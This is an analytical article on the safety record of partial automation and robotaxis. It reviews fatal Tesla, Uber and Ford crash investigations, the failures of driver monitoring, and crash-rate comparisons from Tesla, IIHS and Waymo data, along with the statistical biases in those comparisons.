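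Walter Huang died on a motorway in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018, so restricting Autopilot to motorways would not have saved him. His Tesla Model X was following another car on US Route 101 where a ramp splits off to the left. About six seconds before impact, Autopilot began steering left, out of the lane and into the paved wedge between the main road and the ramp. With no car ahead now, it accelerated from 62 to about 71 mph towards its set speed of 75 and hit the concrete barrier. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake. It detected no hands on the wheel during those six seconds.

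The NTSB found that Autopilot steered into the wedge because of its limitations, and that Huang did not respond because he relied on it too much and was distracted, probably by a game on his phone. It also blamed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers. Autopilot caused the danger in this crash, whereas at Williston it failed to recognise a danger that somebody else had caused. Supervising the car was also harder here, because a driver who looks up to check for traffic may see an empty road and not realise that the car is leaving its lane.

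### A paid supervisor

Uber was trying to build driverless cars and relied on employees to supervise them in the meantime. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its modified Volvos was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never calculated that she was walking into the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an imminent collision. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before acting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, which was far too late for a handover. The car hit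 her at 39 mph and killed her.

The safety driver had been looking down at her phone. She looked up about a second before the collision and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. But it also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its safety drivers ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely checked the video.

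The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could probably have helped. Uber had switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the braking system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### How two Ford drivers satisfied the alerts

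Ford's BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera, and IIHS rated its driver monitoring above Tesla's and GM's. Yet in early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars eight days apart, killing three people.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains how both drivers got past the camera. BlueCruise first alerts a driver who has looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, but a forward glance of only 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver who looked up for 0.2 seconds every five seconds could therefore spend about 96% of the journey looking elsewhere without triggering an alert.

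The San Antonio driver did something close to this on 24 February. He was driving at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 at night, following directions to a charging station, and a Honda had stopped in his lane. The road was straight and lit, so he could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds. His car alerted him to watch the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. BlueCruise classed him as attentive throughout the last five seconds, while his eyes went back and forth between the windscreen and the central screen, resting on the screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. His final look at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. The NTSB puts his total time looking ahead in those five seconds at no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another.

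Neither he nor the car braked. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors may mistake a sign or bridge for a car and cause unnecessary braking. This limit was not in the owner's manual. Emergency braking remained on but never triggered. At normal motorway speeds, this hands-free system probably would not stop for a car parked in its lane, though a driver could easily assume that it would.

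The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction and overreliance on the system. The system's inability to detect the Honda was a contributing factor. The Honda's driver, who died, had about four times the alcohol level at which Texas presumes a person is drunk, which may be why he had stopped there.

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a woman using BlueCruise in Philadelphia was driving at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A car had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped behind it to help. BlueCruise alerted her 26 seconds before the crash, and three seconds later it recorded her eyes as back on the road. For the last five seconds, it recorded with high confidence that she was looking through the windscreen. But a photograph taken two seconds before impact by the camera that tracked her gaze shows her holding what looks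 like a phone just above the steering wheel.

The car first detected the stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact. It sent the command for a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds and never sent one for braking. Both stranded drivers died. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19, about twice the legal limit. It found that the probable cause was her impairment and distraction, stemming from overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. It listed her speed and Ford's failure to restrict that speed as contributing factors. Newsday reported that prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence.

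The evidence of overreliance is weaker in this case. The NTSB could not interview the driver or establish how familiar she was with BlueCruise. She was drunk and going 27 mph over the limit, so she might have hit the stopped cars even in a vehicle with no automation. The San Antonio driver was sober, had owned his car from new and knew how the system worked, so his crash is much better evidence of complacency.

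The NTSB wants Ford's new cars to add up a driver's short glances away from the road over a longer period, and to tell whether the driver is looking at a phone or at the road behind it. It also wants emergency braking to stay on whenever BlueCruise is on, since drivers can now switch the braking off. Braking may be the more dependable fix. The federal rule for later cars requires emergency braking to avoid a stationary car at 62 mph, which takes about 146 feet. The NTSB calculates that if the San Antonio car had begun braking at that distance, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. Based on one study of past crashes, the lower speed would have cut the risk of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

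### "Engaged" does not mean "caused"

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, where traffic has to turn right. It went straight on and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he had passed out while using Tesla's driver assistance, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

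The car's data complicated that account. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The Next Web adds that investigators found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid", and that he faces a manslaughter charge.

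A crash like this still counts as a partial automation crash in the federal data, because the Standing General Order covers crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, regardless of who was controlling the speed at impact. Treating every such crash as a software failure would therefore include this one.

The NTSB had issued only a preliminary report and had not determined the cause of the crash. Fortune (2026) took the finding to suggest that the software was not to blame, and The Next Web's summary wrongly said the NTSB had concluded that the driver caused the crash. The data do not show whether he was conscious or meant to press the accelerator. An override also does not settle every question about the design. In the Benavides case, over an earlier crash in Florida, the driver also had a foot on the accelerator, and the jury still held Tesla partly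 responsible.

Conversely, driver assistance may have played a part in a crash even if nobody mentioned it. On 22 August 2026 a Tesla crossed the grass median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man in an oncoming car. Police said the driver had lost control, but Tesla's report to NHTSA listed the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). The system may have steered the car off the road, or the driver may have overridden it, as in Katy. The public can't tell which because Tesla's report is redacted.

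### NHTSA reviews 956 crashes

NHTSA opened a second Autopilot investigation in August 2021, after a series of Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside about half because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not on, or there was too little data. It sorted the other 467 into three groups.

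| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road where grip was poor, for instance in the wet | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and resemble the San Antonio crash. In 59 of the crashes that NHTSA examined closely, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Most of the drivers braked or steered too late or not at all.

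The 111 accidental switch-offs are a more ordinary kind of wrong human input than the one in Katy. In these handovers, the driver turns the wheel a little too firmly, which ends the automatic steering, and doesn't realise that nobody is steering. Warnings to pay attention may not help much, because the driver has to know what the car is doing as well as what is on the road.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that would operate in so many places, and that people expected more of it than it could do. The agency had come to agree with much of what the NTSB said after the Williston crash, but only seven years and many crashes later.

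Tesla did not agree with the analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. A remote software update made the alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering away from motorways, and suspended the feature for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not limit Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, a restriction the NTSB had asked for in 2017.

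When NHTSA closed the old inquiry, it opened a new one into whether this remedy was adequate. The agency soon listed 20 crashes of cars that had received the update. Twenty crashes among two million cars can't show that the update failed, since NHTSA would need to know how many there would have been without it. But the agency's own tests of updated cars had also raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it, which seems a poor design for a safeguard against inattention.

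### The inquiries into Full Self-Driving

Two further defect investigations concern Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system. In one, NHTSA began examining in October 2025 whether cars using the system break traffic laws, mainly by running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The investigation started with 58 reports covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reprinted Xinhua news agency dispatch. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle.

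Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports that some of the cars stopped completely at the red light and then drove into the junction anyway. A supervisor who sees the car stop can reasonably assume it has detected the light, and may relax just before the mistake. Investigators inferred that the software had probably detected the signal but made the wrong decision. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Maryland, where officials could reproduce the fault, and Tesla changed the software for that location.

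NHTSA added railway crossings to the inquiry in December 2025, and by mid-2026 it had recorded about 80 violations. It has asked Tesla for data from 30 seconds before each one, including whether the car alerted the driver to take over and how long before the violation. Those data would show whether drivers had any realistic chance to intervene. The inquiry covers about 2.9 million cars and, as of 2 September 2026, was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation.

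The other investigation began in October 2024 and concerns glare, fog and dust. NHTSA suspects that the software often fails to detect when its cameras' view is poor, so it warns the driver too late or not at all. The agency has linked this to nine crashes, including one in Arizona in November 2023 that killed a pedestrian, and it was examining six more. It judged that a fix Tesla deployed in June 2024 might have made a difference in only three of the nine. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars, the last stage before it closes the case or seeks a recall.

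The poor-visibility cases are most like the Williston crash, because conditions exceeded what the system could handle and the car failed to warn the driver. The red-light cases are more like the Mountain View crash, because the car itself creates the danger. Neither investigation had led to a recall by early September.

### The handovers nobody investigates

Case files can show how a handover failed, but not how often handovers succeed. Suppose investigators have files on ten fatal crashes in which drivers failed to take over. Those files would look the same whether drivers had faced 1,000 similar errors in all and failed fatally in 1% of them, or had faced a million and failed fatally in 0.001%.

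Successful handovers usually leave no public record. Data from Walter Huang's car showed that in the weeks before his fatal crash, Autopilot had steered towards the barrier he later hit, and he had steered back in time. Investigators learned of these corrections only because he later failed to make one and crashed.

The crashes that reach investigators are not a fair sample either. Emirates 24|7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance. Some carmakers learn of a much larger share of their crashes than others do. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation, about 85% of the national total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla has more of these systems in use, but its cars also send it crash data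 automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash only when the NTSB contacted it a month afterward.

The files also contain little evidence of how people would have coped without automation, though the two Ford cases offer some. In San Antonio, a woman driving an older Chevrolet by hand came upon the same Honda shortly before the crash and changed lanes in time. In Philadelphia, the driver just ahead of the Ford swerved round the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road.

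## Crash rates of cars with a supervising driver

Researchers also compare crashes per mile driven in cars with and without partial automation. The comparison is easy to get wrong because drivers mostly switch these systems on where crashes are already rare.

Americans drove 26% of their miles on interstates in 2021, but only 10% of crashes happened there, according to figures in Cicchino's 2024 study for IIHS. The crash rate per mile on interstates was therefore about 62% lower than the average for all roads (0.10 / 0.26 = 0.38).

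Suppose people used a system only on interstates and it had no effect on safety. If its maker compared its crash rate with the national average, the system would seem to prevent 62% of crashes. Even a system that doubled its users' crash rate would look 23% safer than average.

### Nissans and BMWs

Cicchino dealt with this problem by comparing crashes only on limited-access roads, meaning interstates, freeways and other expressways. She studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, some with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, some with BMW's Driving Assistant Plus. Both are partial automation systems that require hands on the wheel.

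The crash data came from police reports in 17 states between 2013 and 2022, and she estimated miles from odometer readings. She counted only crashes in which the study car hit a vehicle from behind or drifted out of its lane, because such systems might prevent these. She adjusted for the state, the model year, and the driver's age and sex.

Every Rogue with ProPILOT also had AEB and lane departure prevention, which steers the car back if it drifts, so the table compares these Rogues with others that had only the relevant crash avoidance feature.

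| Type of crash | Limited-access roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a vehicle from behind | 26% fewer with ProPILOT | 43% fewer with ProPILOT |
| Leaving the lane | 25% fewer with ProPILOT | 31% fewer with ProPILOT |

Cars with ProPILOT had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on limited-access roads, although both figures are on the edge of statistical significance. Something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference, because the advantage was even larger on slow roads, where people seldom use the system. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only behind another vehicle.

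Better headlights may explain some of the difference. Before adjustment, Rogues with ProPILOT had 12% fewer lane departure crashes per mile on limited-access roads in daylight than Rogues with only lane departure prevention, but 41% fewer in the dark. IIHS (2024) explains that many Rogues of that age had headlights it rated poor, and that cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have better ones. Headlights are a less convincing explanation for the rear-end crashes, because a driver can see the tail lights of the car in front. The people who paid for ProPILOT may also have been more careful drivers.

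Drivers may also have used ProPILOT too little for it to have produced the whole difference. In a trial of Volvo's system, drivers had it on for 8% to 20% of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the version. If Rogue owners used ProPILOT that little, and crashes were spread evenly over their miles, even a perfect system could have prevented at most 20% of their crashes.

The odometer data can't rule out a real benefit, because they don't show where people drove. If ProPILOT owners did more of their driving on freeways than other Rogue owners, the study would understate the benefit on freeways and exaggerate it on slow roads, which fits the pattern in the table. But for this to explain the whole 43% gap, ProPILOT owners would have to do 43% less of their driving on slow roads, a large difference between owners of the same model.

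For the BMWs, Cicchino studied only lane-departure crashes, because the cars with partial automation also had better emergency braking. Those cars had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes than cars with lane departure prevention alone. With only 72 crashes among the cars with partial automation, the true figure could be from 32% fewer to 17% more.

### Insurance claims and Super Cruise

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which works alongside IIHS, studied the same models in 2021 using insurance claims. Rogues with AEB had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT, which adds steering, reduced these claims further.

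On the BMWs, AEB was associated with a 13% reduction in the same kind of claim, and AEB with adaptive cruise control was associated with a 25% reduction. The cars with adaptive cruise control had better emergency braking, which may explain the difference. Adding Driving Assistant Plus made no further difference. HLDI's data come from insurers covering 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States, but they include scrapes in car parks and don't record the type of road. An analysis of these data could therefore miss a modest benefit on motorways.

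Cicchino reports that a 2022 University of Michigan study by Leslie and colleagues compared GM vehicles with and without Super Cruise and found no meaningful difference in rear-end or lane departure crashes on limited-access highways.

All these studies compare cars that have a system with cars that don't, and none records whether the system was on when a car crashed, so they can easily miss the system's effect. In another study, drivers never used Super Cruise in 28% of the vehicles that had it, and nearly half of the rest had it on for less than 10% of their miles on roads where it worked. If a system prevented a fifth of crashes while it was on, and people used it for 10% of their miles, the cars that had it would crash only 2% less. A system that caused a fifth more crashes while it was on would be just as hard to detect.

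IIHS's president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That reasonably describes what the studies found, but the studies covered early designs and don't rule out a benefit from newer ones.

The possible benefit of partial automation on highways is small. Only 6% of police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstates. If people used partial automation for half their interstate miles, it could prevent at most about 3% of all crashes, and automatic emergency braking already prevents some of those.

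### Tesla's own figures

Tesla's cars record when Full Self-Driving (FSD) is on, so the company can compare miles driven with and without it. FSD works on city streets, where most crashes happen, so it could prevent far more of them than a system that works only on motorways.

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page advertised "7x fewer major and minor collisions" in early 2026, and by November the company was claiming nine times fewer major collisions, according to Motorhead. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that the February statistics were based on 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles driven with FSD in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles.

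A collision is "major" if an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as an explosive seat-belt tensioner, goes off. It is "minor" if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds but no such restraint goes off. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, regardless of who was at fault.

The most detailed figures are in Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence the company assembled for European approval. They cover North America from January to October 2025. The FSD figures are for cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, and the manual figures are for Teslas with active safety features such as AEB. Tesla says it spent several months auditing the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

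| Type of road | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 46% | 63% | 0.213 | 0.118 | 45% lower |
| Arterial | 10% | 11% | 0.459 | 0.144 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 33% | 22% | 0.760 | 0.383 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 11% | 4% | 0.999 | 0.597 | 40% lower |
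| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.507 | 0.200 | 61% lower |

The manual cars had 12,668 major collisions in 25 billion miles, and the FSD cars had 382 in 1.9 billion.

Part of the 61% difference in the bottom row arises because FSD cars did more of their driving on highways, where crashes are less frequent. Manually driven Teslas crashed 58% less per mile on highways than on all roads, and ordinary cars show a similar drop on interstates. If the FSD cars had kept their crash rate on each type of road but driven the same mix of roads as the manual cars, they would have had 0.262 major collisions per million miles, and the difference would shrink to 48%.

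Goodall (2024) earlier made a similar adjustment to Tesla's published figures for Autopilot. According to Cicchino, this brought the crash rates with and without Autopilot closer together than Tesla had reported. In the newer data for FSD, however, most of the difference remains after the adjustment.

In Tesla's data, the rate of major collisions on FSD away from highways fell by about 41% between 2024 and 2025, after a major software release. On highways it rose by 17%, though that could easily be chance. The drop away from highways suggests that drivers there did not become complacent enough to cancel out the improvement in the software. But FSD mileage grew about 4.5 times in that year, so many of the people supervising in 2025 may have been new to it and not yet complacent.

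### Where "seven times safer" comes from

In 2025, Teslas using FSD went about 2.5 times as far between major collisions as manually driven Teslas with active safety features, or 1.9 times as far after adjusting for the mix of roads. Tesla gets larger multiples by comparing FSD with an estimated average for all American vehicles.

*New Tesla FSD safety data*, by the automated-vehicle safety researcher Koopman, reviews the report Tesla published in November 2025 and shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In Tesla's highway figures, FSD cars went 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle, but only 1.8 times as far as manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

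One reason is that the average car is older than a new Tesla. Tesla puts the average age of vehicles on North American roads at 12.6 years, so many lack automatic emergency braking and other features that come with a new Tesla. A driver deciding whether to turn on FSD already has those features.

Tesla also counts different crashes for FSD than for the average American driver. Tesla explains that its American average uses federal estimates of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Some of those vehicles had no airbag deployment, so their crashes count against the average driver, but similar crashes don't count against FSD. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* relays a Reuters finding that Tesla's comparison included even minor fender-benders. The method on Tesla's website leaves out crashes that needed no tow, which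 makes it less lopsided, but it still favours FSD.

Federal data don't separate highway driving from other driving in the way Tesla's data do, so Tesla estimated the split from the pattern among its own cars when driven manually. The company acknowledges these limitations and says the comparison within its own fleet is the most valid one. That is correct, and it is a good reason for Tesla to advertise the smaller number from that comparison.

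According to Carscoops, a Tesla policy manager told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives, which is about four-fifths of American road deaths in 2024. The estimate came from American data and assumed that every vehicle was a Tesla using FSD. A difference in crashes that deploy airbags can't support the estimate, and Tesla doesn't publish a separate death rate for FSD.

In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's safety claims or requested the underlying crash data. They also urged the agency to strengthen its reporting requirements.

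### What could explain the remaining difference

FSD may be responsible for some or all of the 48% that remains after adjusting for road mix. But drivers choose when to switch it on, and Tesla acknowledges that its figures don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the route. Someone who uses FSD on a clear afternoon and takes over in a snowstorm gives FSD the easier miles, and adjusting for road type corrects only part of this bias.

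The drivers and cars may also differ between the FSD and manual groups. In Cicchino's study, Nissan Rogue drivers under 25 had about 2.5 times as many rear-end crashes per mile as those aged 25 to 64. If young people are less likely to pay for FSD, that alone would lower its crash rate. The FSD cars are also probably newer on average, because Tesla limited the FSD group to cars with its newer computer but did not limit the manual group this way.

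Koopman also objects to the five-second rule. If a driver sees trouble coming, takes over and crashes six seconds later, the rule classes the crash as manual driving, although NHTSA's reporting order would count it because its limit is 30 seconds. Koopman adds that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. By a rough calculation from Tesla's table, Tesla would have to be missing about 350 FSD crashes, beyond the 382 it counted, to erase the 48% difference. That seems like a lot for late takeovers alone, though several biases together could account for that many.

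Koopman wrote that "we can conclude nothing useful" about FSD's practical safety from the November 2025 report, but that judgment is too harsh for the newer figures, which define highways as limited-access roads and divide other roads into three types. FSD may still have no effect, but the other explanations would now have to account for a difference of nearly half. IIHS's studies did not include FSD, so they don't contradict Tesla here.

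Tesla's other evidence is less informative. Its file reports 74% to 84% fewer emergency braking events on FSD than in manual driving, depending on road type. This may mean that FSD gets into fewer dangerous situations. But if the cameras miss an object, both FSD and the emergency braking may fail to respond, and the car would record no braking event.

Tesla also reports 793,000 miles of FSD testing in Europe without a collision caused by the system. Manually driven Teslas in North America have a major collision about once every two million miles, so an ordinary driver would probably not have had one in 793,000 miles either.

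### Counts without miles

The Standing General Order provides figures that Tesla doesn't choose. A crash within the order's 30-second limit is reportable only if it was serious enough, for example if an airbag deployed or a vehicle needed a tow (Electrek, *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month*, 2026). *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) gives Tesla's monthly counts.

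| Month in 2026 | Tesla crashes reported |
|---|---|
| March | 135 |
| May | 207 |
| June | 209 |
| July | 236 |

July's crash total was a record and 75% higher than March's. The crash rate stayed the same if Tesla's customers also drove 75% more miles on these systems in July, fell by about 13% if they drove twice as many, and rose by 75% if they drove the same number. The federal reports don't include miles driven, so they don't show which of these happened.

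The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Tesla files most of the reports, but its customers probably also drive the most miles with driver assistance, as Lambert (2026) accepts in an article critical of the company, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*.

Motorhead argues that crashes on FSD are growing faster than miles driven. Federal data show 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026. Of these, 536 were on highways, up 160% from the year before, and 414 were elsewhere, up 186%. These figures include crashes on Autopilot as well as FSD.

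A change in where people use FSD could explain some of this. Between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026, the share of FSD miles driven on non-highway roads rose from 36% to 42%. If crash rates on each type of road had stayed at their 2025 levels, that shift alone would have raised FSD's overall rate of major collisions by about 7%.

The federal data are also hard to reconcile with Tesla's. Motorhead's growth rates imply about 350 airbag crashes in the first nine months of 2025 across all of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Tesla's file has 382 major collisions in ten months, even though it covers only newer cars on FSD and uses a much shorter time limit. Tesla's total also includes Canada and crashes in which only a seat-belt tensioner fired, which may explain the mismatch. Outsiders can't check this because Tesla redacts the crash narrative and software version from nearly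 all its reports.

### What would settle it

No study has convincingly shown that partial automation in the early motorway systems prevents more crashes than AEB and lane departure prevention do, and none has shown that it causes more crashes. Tesla's data show fewer major collisions per mile on every type of road when customers have FSD on, but they don't establish that FSD is the reason. Even a proven benefit under supervision would not mean that a car was ready to drive alone.

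Tesla could reduce the uncertainty without collecting new data. It could publish crashes that happened within 30 seconds of FSD being on, and compare the same drivers in cars of the same age. Deaths and serious injuries matter more than airbag deployments, and Tesla could count some of them by matching its records to police reports. Other carmakers would need to publish how many miles people drive with their systems on, and on which roads.

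A randomised trial would be better still. Tesla could give FSD to a random selection of owners who don't have it and compare their crashes, including those with the system off, with the crashes of similar owners who didn't receive it. Easy roads, careful drivers and late takeovers would no longer bias the result. If FSD halves major collisions and people use it for 40% of their miles, a year's data from about 60,000 cars in each group would probably be enough to detect the benefit. Tesla has more than three million cars in the United States.

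## Crash rates of cars with no driver

Crash figures for driverless cars avoid the main problem with Tesla's, because no owner chooses when to switch the system on and nobody in the driver's seat catches its mistakes. But it is hard to count the same kinds of crash for driverless cars and for people. Until June 2025 the Standing General Order required companies to report almost any contact, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. People report much less. By a federal estimate, more than half of American crashes, and about a third of those that injure someone, are never reported to the police.

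### Would a reasonable person call the police?

Teoh and colleagues dealt with this in their July 2026 study for IIHS by reading the companies' descriptions of each crash. They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because General Motors and Cruise, its driverless-taxi subsidiary, both had to report the same crashes, and removing them left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. Two more had descriptions too incomplete to use, which left 736.

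The three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. A crash that set off an airbag always counted, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene usually didn't. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both groups, which made up 22% of the total.

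Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so only Waymo could be compared with human drivers. Its cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles with no driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a statistical margin of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million miles against 1.49.

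The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgment about which crashes to count. They ruled out 308 of the 372 crashes in their sample of Waymo cars with no driver. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if they had wrongly ruled out about 140 of the 308.

That much error seems unlikely. Police involvement appears in the federal records for 68% of the crashes coded as yes and 16% of those coded as no. If the police really would have recorded that 16%, and the share was the same for Waymo as for everyone else, that would add about 50 crashes, and Waymo's rate would still be about 44% below the human rate.

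### City by city

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

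The Austin figure means very little. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had two.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers was only half as large in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Much of the difference may come from unreported human crashes. In the San Francisco area, 53% of police-reported crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes around San Francisco are missing from police records. Arizona also has a lower reporting threshold, $300 of damage versus California's $1,000. Injury crashes are less likely to go unreported, and Waymo's rate of those in San Francisco was 76% below the human rate, though Waymo had only five such crashes.

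The official estimate of miles driven by people around San Francisco also jumped by 29% in 2024, which lowered the human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the state reports its data.

### Slow streets and empty cars

The study left out motorways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them in those years. The remaining roads still didn't match exactly, because the human figures cover whole urban areas, including Oakland in San Francisco's case, while Waymo served only part of each. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's happened where the limit was above 45 mph.

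Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport research centre, thinks it unfair to compare robotaxis' slow driving with human driving on faster roads (quoted in Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). It's unclear which side this mismatch favours. Teslas driven by hand have more major collisions per mile on small local streets than on arterial roads, so slow streets may make Waymo's crash count look worse, but they probably also make its crashes less severe.

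Waymo's empty trips are a clearer advantage. Nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 crashes, so those crashes could not injure anyone in the Waymo. Phil Koopman told Zipper he would expect a robotaxi to do only a third as much harm to its occupants as an ordinary taxi. An ordinary taxi carries one or two people, counting the driver, while a robotaxi carries one or none.

The study's figures allow a rough correction for empty cars. Of the 33 crashes with someone aboard, 15 caused an injury or had an outcome the records don't make clear. If the same proportion of the empty cars' crashes had fallen into this group, there would have been about 29 such crashes in all. Counting all of them as injury crashes gives 0.58 per million miles, still about 60% below the human rate. Empty seats therefore explain some, but not most, of the difference in injuries, and they don't explain the 68% difference in crashes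 of all kinds.

The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right baseline for estimating how a city's crashes would change if Waymos replaced a typical mix of drivers. Comparing a Waymo with a sober, attentive driver would require a crash rate for such drivers, and nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive.

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey concludes that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". His conclusion is well supported for Waymo's cars on ordinary streets in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to the end of 2024.

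### Waymo's own count

Waymo's figures cover more than five times the distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Atlanta and the four areas in the IIHS study. On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes on those miles with the number it would expect from human drivers.

| Crashes, any party at fault | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
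|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| An airbag went off in the Waymo or equivalent car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row represents only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo takes this category from police reports and marks the outcome as unknown if it can't obtain a report in time. Missing reports could therefore make its record look better, and with so few crashes, even two or three missing reports would matter. The airbag figures are more reliable because they include about 80 Waymo crashes and aren't distorted by empty cars, since a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard.

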